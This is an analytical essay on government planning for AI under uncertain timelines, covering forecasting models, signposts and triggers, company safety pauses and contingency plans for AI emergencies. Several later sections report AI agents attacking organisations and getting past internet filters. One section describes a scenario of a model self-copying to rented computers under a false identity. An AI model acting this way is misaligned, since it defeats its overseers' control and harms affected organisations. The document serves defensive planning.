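A planner who thinks early AI is unlikely might still put more effort into preparing for it than its probability seems to justify, mainly because there would be less time to prepare, so fewer people will have worked on the problem before it arrives. An extra researcher probably adds more when 100 others have worked on a problem than when 1,000 have. People working today are also the only ones who can help if AI arrives soon, whereas people still at school can help if it arrives in 2050.

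Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. It compares the value of extra safety work for AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with work for AI that arrives "later" (in 20 to 70 years):

- value(soon) ÷ value(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that people will do before AI arrives. The formula assumes that each doubling of total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as work on later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

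A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so an early contribution keeps growing until AI arrives. It replaced the last two ratios with the amount of work people had already done on each problem. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates came from only five to eight people and varied widely. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the first model's answer.

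In 2015, "soon" meant before 2035. In early 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was about 2033, so 0.22 now looks far too low for the ratio of the probability of early AI to that of late AI. If the two were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the two models would give ratios of 15 and 3 in favour of early AI. Other things have changed, including how many people work on the problem, so those figures are not a sound basis for setting a budget. They do suggest that the main reason for neglecting early AI in 2015, its low probability, is much weaker now.

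Another argument compares the harm from preparing too late with the harm from preparing too early. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, a government caught unprepared could face dangerous AI without safeguards, whereas one that prepared too soon would still have a useful testing team. But money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature rules can also burden small firms more than large ones, obstruct open-source developers and delay defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent. Sarma and colleagues also note that people could use the argument to justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

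These objections are much stronger against rules than against a testing team. A team set up to prepare for AI in 2028 can still test models in 2040, but a rule written for 2028 models may by then be doing harm without preventing any. Unless a government also compares the cost of preparing with the expected loss it would avoid, it cannot tell when it has spent enough. In the staged example, the loss is five times the cost of full preparation, so full preparation is better than doing nothing only if the chance of fast progress is above 20%.

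Planners who favour early dates also risk their credibility. Cotton-Barratt notes that if early AI has a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99 cases people will later think the chance was effectively zero. Those who spent years preparing for it will look foolish, and others may take later AI less seriously. Cotton-Barratt suspects that fear of looking foolish deters people from working on early AI more than a liking for close, concrete problems attracts them to it. The loss of attention for later AI is a separate danger, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it should be possible to guard against it. A ministry can protect its credibility by publishing its reasons in advance. If it says that it is insuring against a one-in-five chance and AGI has not arrived by 2030, that will be the outcome it expected. It loses this protection if the minister publicly says that AGI is coming in 2028.

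### Spreading work across timelines

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord argued that different kinds of work are best done at different times. Distant problems are hard to see clearly, so early research on a specific danger may turn out to address the wrong one. Work that corrects an organisation's course, trains people or recruits more of them is better done early, because the benefits last or grow. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

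Experts at the time forecast a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Ord thought specific research might be less than a tenth as valuable if done early rather than later, while recruiting or correcting course might be ten times as valuable. In a later note, he accepted Cotton-Barratt's reason for doing some research early, as a hedge in case the danger came sooner than expected.

By 2026 Ord was worried that specialists in AI risk may be doing too much to prepare for early AI, though he thinks governments and academics do too little. He isn't sure about the specialists, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. His example of slower work is a book, which takes about five years to go from a first plan to having much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still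 the best choice if, before that reduction, it would be more than 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project.

That result depends heavily on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would more likely than not come too late, so it would have to be over twice as valuable as the quick project. Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time. His guess seems reasonable for people with his timelines but is probably too high for people with Kokotajlo's.

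A plan for late AI should also rely less on present conditions. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a market crash may have removed some of those companies, and voters facing high unemployment may accept laws that are unthinkable today. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to be less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world, and to spend less time on daily AI news. For example, a ministry might write testing agreements that cover any developer above a certain level of capability, instead of naming specific companies.

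Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both. Whatever date AI arrives, some of those efforts will fail, so a minister who judges each one alone will be tempted to cut the ones that make the whole portfolio safe. Funders can divide this work more easily than governments can. A foundation can find out what others are funding and fill the gaps, but only a government can pass laws, so it has to cover both early and late AI itself.

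### What to start now

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those that are worthwhile on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. They put technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI in the first group. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense if they are long. The division is useful, but most measures have a slow part and a fast part, and these can belong in different groups.

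| Measure | Start now | Can wait for signs | How much timelines matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and evaluation | Core team, vetting, access to models | Most staff and computing power | Little, unless AI arrives before the team is ready |
| Safety research | Training researchers, work with many stages, quick protections for current models | Research that depends on how future systems work | More for the mix of projects than for the total |
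| Retraining | Laws, funding rules, capacity to enrol people | Most courses and payments | A lot |
| Emergency powers | A law with narrow conditions for use | Using the powers | Little for the law, a lot for its use |

Even a testing team would come too late on the shortest credible timelines, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many other preparations might too. They recommend starting at once and prioritizing whatever can be ready quickly. They also think security measures should be based on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing team too early. A team of borrowed staff, like the one in the spreadsheet example, meets both recommendations.

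Safety research needs a mix of near-term and longer-term work, for the reasons Ord gave in 2014. A funder could pay for protections that work on current models and for training doctoral students who will be useful in five years, and postpone research on the details of later systems until those details are clearer. Google DeepMind's preference for measures it can put in place quickly makes sense for a developer that might need them next year, but a public funder with a longer horizon can also support slower work.

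Retraining depends more on timelines, because what AI can do will affect how many people need it and which skills are worth teaching. Sarma and colleagues warn that setting up a response takes years of legislation and administration. If officials wait until unemployment rises to begin that work, many workers will lose their jobs before any help exists. In a very fast transition, retraining might not help much, because there may be few new jobs to retrain people for. That is a reason to build an enrolment and payment system that can also deliver income support, and to delay choosing courses.

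Emergency powers are easy to keep in reserve but slow to create. A parliament might need a year to pass a law that lets a minister halt a dangerous training run, and there may be less warning than that. If it rushes the law through in a crisis, it is more likely to make the powers too broad. But if it passes the law early, a later government could misuse the powers when there is no emergency. Narrow conditions, court review and an expiry date would reduce that risk while keeping the law ready for use.

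## Signs to watch and thresholds that change the plan

A ministry that starts small delays most of its spending until signs of fast AI progress appear. It therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a sign, who will look for it, and how much one sign should change the plan. Military planners and flood engineers have worked on these questions for decades, mostly with signs that are easier to interpret than signs of AI progress.

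### What a plan takes for granted

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Planners begin with an existing plan and take five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan and keep those whose failure would force significant changes to it.
2. For each one, look for plausible events within the planning period that would break it.
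3. Choose signposts that would show the assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, or help break it if the planners would prefer that.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Part of the ministry's list might look like this:

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
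|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies let the testing team examine models before release | A company keeps its best model for internal use | Longer gaps between internal use and release | A law that requires access | An agreement to share an ally's test results |
| Engineers will work for government pay | Companies raise salaries sharply | More candidates decline offers | A special pay scale | Staff on loan from universities |
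| Displaced office workers can move to other office jobs | AI takes over those jobs too | Retrained workers still unemployed after a year | Subsidies for firms that hire them | A payment system that can deliver income support |

The first step is harder than it looks, because organisations rarely write down the assumptions they depend on most. Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*.

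Dewar and colleagues looked for events that could break the Army's assumptions by asking 16 people at RAND to imagine knowing nothing about the previous 30 years. Each person could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before giving an opinion on the Army. They asked, for example, whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman and whether the Army had taken on more work at home. An official could imagine a five-year absence in the same way, and might ask whether graduates still find office jobs. Such questions are good candidates for signposts because the official would presumably change the plan if the answer were a surprise.

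A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations became the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues point out that even UN interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would not show that this was happening. Planners have to collect instances for and against, and judge when they have enough. Faking is a concern with AI because a company may want to sound advanced to investors and harmless to regulators.

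Specific signposts help. Dewar and colleagues retell the strategist Peter Schwartz's story about the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on European countries continuing to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of their markets. Shell's planners identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser, which gave Shell an early and fairly clear sign of such an opening.

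There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test.

### Pathways on the Thames

Flood planners add timing to this approach. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed finding the conditions under which each measure would stop working and mapping which other measures could replace it. Planners define each limit as a condition, such as a sea level, so the date it is reached depends on how fast conditions change.

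Suppose a flood wall can cope with another 40 cm of sea-level rise, and its replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, the wall will last 80 years and the decision to replace it can wait 60. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, the wall will last 40 years and the decision can wait only 20. Doubling the rate cuts the time left to decide by two-thirds.

London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river, closes against dangerous tides, and it will have to close more often as the sea rises. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and the Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the Barrier less reliable. The practical limit is an average of about 50 closures a year. Raising the defences upstream would let higher tides through safely, so the Barrier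 could close less often and last longer.

Officials monitor ten indicators in the Thames Estuary, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and properties at risk. They check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten-year review found that sea-level rise had accelerated and could reach 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

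The first full update changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists.

| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for raising downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time for downstream defences | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Deadline for deciding the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |

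Officials now allow 30 years instead of 20 to get the replacement or upgrade working by 2070 because, according to the agency, planning and approval take time. The downstream deadline stayed the same, but planning for it must begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. An alarm tied only to sea level would not have prompted either change, because both came from officials revising their estimates of how long their own work would take.

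The update also reopened the choice of what to build. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the Barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become much closer, so it returned flood storage and a new barrier near Tilbury to the list. It will reassess all the options by 2030.

Even this plan may be running late. On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, reported that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 and that closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. This is a second-hand account of what unnamed officials said. If they are right and the work still takes 30 years, the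 decision was due between 2020 and 2030. Yet sea level changes slowly, is physical and is publicly measured, and few signs of AI progress have any of those advantages.

### How far one sign should change a belief

Suppose the ministry gives fast AI progress a 20% chance. Experts tell it that a certain sign would appear within a year in 80% of fast worlds and in 10% of slow ones. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are fast, and 16 of those show the sign. The other 80 are slow, and 8 of those show it too. If the sign appears, the ministry must be in one of these 24 worlds:

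- Chance of fast progress, given the sign = 16 ÷ (16 + 8) = 67%

If the sign does not appear, 4 fast worlds and 72 slow ones remain, so the chance falls to about 5%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The sign is eight times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, so the ministry multiplies the odds by 8 and gets 2 to 1.

In the earlier example with only fast and slow progress, waiting was best when the probability of fast progress was below 30%, and the emergency programme was best when it was above 50%. This one sign would therefore move the ministry from waiting to the emergency programme. An official who started at 5% would reach only about 30%, and would see little difference between waiting and broad preparation. People who read a sign in the same way can still disagree about what to do because they started with different probabilities.

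A dramatic event may be weak evidence. If a record test score would appear in 80% of fast worlds and 40% of slow ones, seeing it should raise a 20% belief in a fast world only to 33%. Several signs together can be strong evidence if they are independent. Two signs like the one in the first example would raise the same belief from 20% to 94%. But if both come from the same company announcement, the second adds almost nothing.

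The ministry can also choose how sensitive to make a trigger. A lower threshold catches more of the fast worlds but causes more false alarms. In the table below, missing a fast world counts as a loss of 100.

| Trigger level | Set off in fast worlds | Set off in slow worlds | Misses per 100 worlds | False alarms per 100 worlds | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 40 |
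|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 1 | 24 | 340 | 1,060 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 4 | 8 | 480 | 720 |
| High | 50% | 2% | 10 | 1.6 | 1,016 | 1,064 |

The low trigger is best when the response takes little effort, such as calling a meeting or asking a company for data, and the medium one is better when the response takes a lot of effort or money. A plan can use both, with a low trigger for starting a review and a higher one for starting the hiring. The low trigger will usually be reached earlier, which matters when the lead time is long.

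The 80% and the 10% are opinions, because nobody can count how often the sign appears in fast and slow worlds. If officials write the figures down before the sign appears, they at least can't adjust them afterwards to suit what they already believed.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggested another way to connect signs to scenarios in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario, and forecasters estimate the answers. To tell the British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy apart, for example, the ministry could ask whether graduate unemployment will rise by two percentage points within a year, whether large firms will cut office staff, and whether allied governments will agree on safety standards. If forecasts for the whole cluster start moving towards one scenario, the ministry has a warning before the events happen.

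A cluster of forecasting questions is harder to misread than a single question, and forecasters build up a record that others can check. But one impressive new model can move every answer at once, so planners can easily count the same evidence several times. Forecasters who underestimate progress, as many did in the surveys described earlier, would also give the warning late.

### Candidate signposts for AI

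In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed warning signs at a meeting in the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), recommends basing signposts on what AI can do in practice, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, rather than on academic test scores. The table below adapts and extends a broader set of indicators from Sarma and colleagues.

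| Area | Signpost | What it helps officials judge | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI completes software projects that take people several weeks | Whether current methods are enough for AGI | Developers and outside testers with access |
| AI research | Share of research work that AI does, and how much faster progress becomes | Whether progress will accelerate | Developers |
| Dangerous uses | AI carries out a complex attack instead of only giving advice | Whether to tighten security | Developers and security agencies with access |
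| Investment | Cost of the largest training runs, and whether larger runs still bring gains | How long the present trend can last | Developers and investors |
| Adoption | Firms move beyond trials, and national productivity rises | How soon the economy will change | Firms, then statistics offices |
| Jobs | Job losses, wages and whether retrained workers find work | When to expand courses and payments | Statistics offices |

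The signposts for adoption and jobs suit the retraining scheme. The testing team needs those for capability and research, which are harder to interpret.

### Why the signs are hard to read

Tests of AI soon stop being useful. MMLU, which tests expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the leading model scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the level of human experts, and the test could no longer separate the best models. Some scores also reflect earlier exposure to the questions. According to research cited by Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training.

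Harder tests have not lasted much longer. Sarma and colleagues recommend FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a test designed to last far longer. By September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A score can also depend on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzle environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7% with its standard software. The same model scored 99.9% that day with software that used OpenAI's memory-management features. If the ministry had set a trigger at 80%, its officials could have argued about whether the model had reached it.

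METR's time horizons avoid some of these problems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI succeeds half the time. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long-timeline assumptions when AI can complete multi-week software projects alone. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, five times as long as METR can reliably measure, so AI could reach this threshold without anyone being able to confirm it.

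The automation of AI research may be the most important sign, and AI companies hold nearly all the evidence of it. Sarma and colleagues say the most informative data, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code, are private. Much of what companies publish comes from staff who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

A company can honestly report very different figures for how much of its AI work is automated. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026) reports that, also according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Depending on the measure, Anthropic is either well past the 50% level that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger or about halfway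 to it. Neither figure shows how much faster research has become, because companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

Officials can reduce these problems by asking for the same internal measures every quarter and having outsiders check them. METR's stay inside Anthropic, described earlier, shows that such access is possible.

### Whether a threshold should fix the response

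An if-then commitment states in advance what an organisation will do if AI reaches a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky argued for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company might promise, for example, that if its model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, it would not release the model without strong protections against misuse. People who disagree about when such a model will exist, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the promise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes capability tests used this way as tripwires rather than forecasts.

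Committing early also makes it harder to find excuses later. When a company has a valuable model ready for release, its managers have a strong incentive to decide that the danger is smaller than they thought.

Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing a plan but doubt that tripwires should determine the response. They observe that AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. They think people will struggle to specify thresholds in advance, will argue about their significance when they are reached, and cannot foresee everything that should shape the response.

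AI's record of passing examinations is weak evidence against if-then commitments, because governments had not promised to do anything when it passed. If anything, the record suggests that a milestone changes little without a prepared response. A stronger objection is that thresholds are hard to specify, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate. Mengesha and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to if-then commitments, add that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They also expect competition to defeat voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce the commitments.

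A trigger can fix some parts of a response and leave others open, which narrows the dispute. The Thames plan fixes the dates of reviews and the deadline for a decision, but not what to build. The ministry could likewise keep its contingency plan's two-day deadline for access and add a two-week deadline for a decision, since both steps do little harm if the warning is false. It could leave a halt to training to a minister's judgement, because a halt would be expensive and hard to specify in advance.

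### What the AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed that pledge before anyone outside the company could see it tested. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under a new version of the safety policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Companies are most likely to need a pause when the race is close, so the exception removes much of the pledge's force.

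*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month before that report, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The timing suggests that the company was reacting to those incidents rather than to a capability threshold.

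OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best case for published thresholds. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it limited access to the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

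In this case, a published threshold seems to have shaped the response. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, which is the right approach when a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided which safeguards were enough. It began releasing Astra two days after confirming the Critical level.

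OpenAI's High rating for cyberattacks gave little warning of the Critical one. The company first treated a new model as High on 5 February, and less than seven months later Astra became its first Critical model. A government that began a four-year programme in response to the High rating would have had almost nothing ready by then.

OpenAI's pause in training in August was closer to an improvised decision. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and on 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Axios' headline, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), suggests that the existing rules had not worked well.

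A second pause followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The pause probably did not follow from a clear public trigger, since the two news agencies disagree about what set it off.

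OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which gives outsiders no measurable condition to check. Later that month the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

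These pauses followed cases in which agents went beyond what their developers had allowed. The capability threshold that made Astra a Critical model instead measures what a model could do if someone directed it to attack. A ministry that copied only the companies' capability thresholds would therefore have missed the signs that stopped work in 2026. It could add signposts for behaviour, such as an agent getting outside its test environment, and require companies to report each case within a fixed number of days.

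Outsiders may soon see more of what happens inside AI companies. In September Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The evaluators' value to a government will depend on whether they can report a crossed threshold or an escaped agent without the company's permission.

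## Contingency plans for AI emergencies and job losses

Someone has to act when a signpost reaches its trigger. The ministry's plan for what to do if a company automates its research already assigns the main tasks. To use it in a real emergency, officials would also need to know who is on duty at night, which law they are relying on and when the emergency is over.

A usable contingency plan specifies an event, how to detect it and who is responsible. It also covers legal powers, people, equipment and how to end the response. One missing part can make the rest useless. For example, a minister with the power to disconnect a data centre cannot use that power if nobody in government can find out which data centre is involved.

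AI developers can use a similar structure. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed for them, with four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. In the first stage, staff choose triggers, such as unusual patterns of use, and write down who does what when one occurs. A government's plan depends much more on legal powers than a developer's, because a developer can restrict its own model at any time but a government usually has to make somebody else do it.

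### An AI system on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a useful test case, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose it does this on a Friday night, having rented the computers in the name of an invented company.

| Part of the plan | What the ministry would settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Event | A developer or cloud company has good reason to think a model is running outside its developer's control |
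| Detection | Developers' records of outgoing data, cloud companies' records of new customers, and a phone line that officials answer at night |
| Owner | One named department, with a senior official on call |
| Powers | Orders to cloud companies to keep records, identify a customer and disconnect computers |
| People | Engineers who know the model, cybercrime investigators and a duty lawyer |
| Equipment | Phones and computers the model is unlikely to have compromised, and a current list of data centres |
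| Standing down | An expiry date for the orders, and a test for ending the search |

An escaped AI could easily go undetected. A cloud company renting it computers would see a customer who pays on time, and its developer may not notice that it has left. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems in July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

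Officials then have to decide how serious the event is. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale, with isolated incidents at Level 2 and a fundamental breakdown in the means of controlling AI at Level 5. A single escaped copy might look like Level 2, but renting computers under a false name would probably count as evidence of strategic concealment, which the scale lists among the signs of Level 4. The ministry's plan should therefore let officials go straight to a higher level.

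In Britain, it is unclear which department is responsible for AI emergencies. The science department has the AI experts, other parts of government deal with cyberattacks, and the Cabinet Office coordinates national emergencies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. In a March 2026 reply, a science minister described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI under control, but did not name a lead department or a response plan.

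New legal powers may also apply to the wrong company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. This would work for a model on the developer's own computers, but the developer may have no control over a copy on somebody else's. The ministry would therefore need powers over cloud companies, and another government's help if the computers are abroad. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a similar bill, and ITPro expected that any such bill could take months to become law.

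A shutdown can also do harm, because businesses may suddenly lose AI services they depend on. Officials who know which hospitals and banks use a data centre can warn them first, and will probably hesitate less before ordering a shutdown.

It is also hard to know when to stop, since no search can prove that every copy is gone. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that legislators should limit the trigger, scope and duration of emergency powers before a crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The ministry could adopt that limit and let investigators keep searching under ordinary law afterwards.

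Cato would not let a company's internal warning justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny. That is a sensible safeguard against panic, but a model could make more copies of itself while officials wait for the review. The ministry could act on a company's warning alone to disconnect one customer for 48 hours, but require an independent finding for a wider shutdown.

### What risk registers can miss

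Governments usually decide which emergencies to plan for by ranking them. The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Departments estimate the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which helps ministers compare very different dangers. Once a risk is in the classified assessment, the government makes a lead department responsible for planning for it.

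A novel AI event is hard to fit into this system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) gives the period as two to five years. The likelihood limit alone should not exclude an escaped model, since an estimate of even 1% a year is a thousand times the limit. The greater difficulty is justifying any estimate for an event with no history, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about extinction.

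A Cabinet Office minister explained in February 2026, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that the 2025 register mentions AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a medium- or long-term pressure. The minister added that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control. In July the Cabinet Office was still discussing AI under longer-term challenges. Treating AI as a long-term risk suits deepfakes and gradual job losses, but a model that escapes needs a lead department within hours.

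Planning for one worst case per risk can also prepare a country for the wrong version of an event, as when Britain planned for an influenza pandemic and then faced Covid-19. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method and may use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

### Planning from capabilities

In capability-based planning, planners take a varied set of scenarios, ask what the government would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to the capabilities that recur. The power to make a cloud company disconnect a customer, for instance, would help against an escaped AI model and against criminals who rent computers to attack hospitals. Officials can agree that this power is worth having even if they disagree about which threat is more likely.

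Defence and emergency planners already work this way, but their results depend on the scenarios they start with. The US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list also emphasised terrorism.

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of the method for AI. It covered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each class by asking three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, they asked whether the AI capability was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Each combination of answers defined a slot for one scenario, which made eight slots per class and 32 in total. If more than one scenario fitted a slot, the team generally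 chose the more severe one. The paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few slots apparently stayed empty.

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off (the action) a deployed AI system (the target), and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
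- Deployable: could a generally competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could replace it?

They also scored effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A side-effect score of 1 means using the capability takes only money and effort, and a 3 means it causes severe harm, for example to people who were never at much risk. The scenarios also had severity ratings, from 1 (national crisis) to 3 (existential catastrophe).

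Governments with different priorities could then use the same ratings. The team tried five decision rules, each based on the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it is |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, and free of severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Fully effective and free of severe side effects |
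| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case | Necessary and at least partly effective, in an existential scenario |

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost all of them. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on those two before settling its attitude to risk.

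The decisive-only rule gave a different order. Mobilising institutions passed in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while cutting off a deployed system passed in nine (32%). On these ratings, coordination helps in many crises but is rarely decisive, and a government that only appointed lead departments would still be unable to stop most of them.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed the most preparation. In some of them, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were indispensable. The study also measured the gap between what each class of scenarios required and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

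The team describes all these figures as illustrative. It rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. A full version would take thousands of judgements from outside experts.

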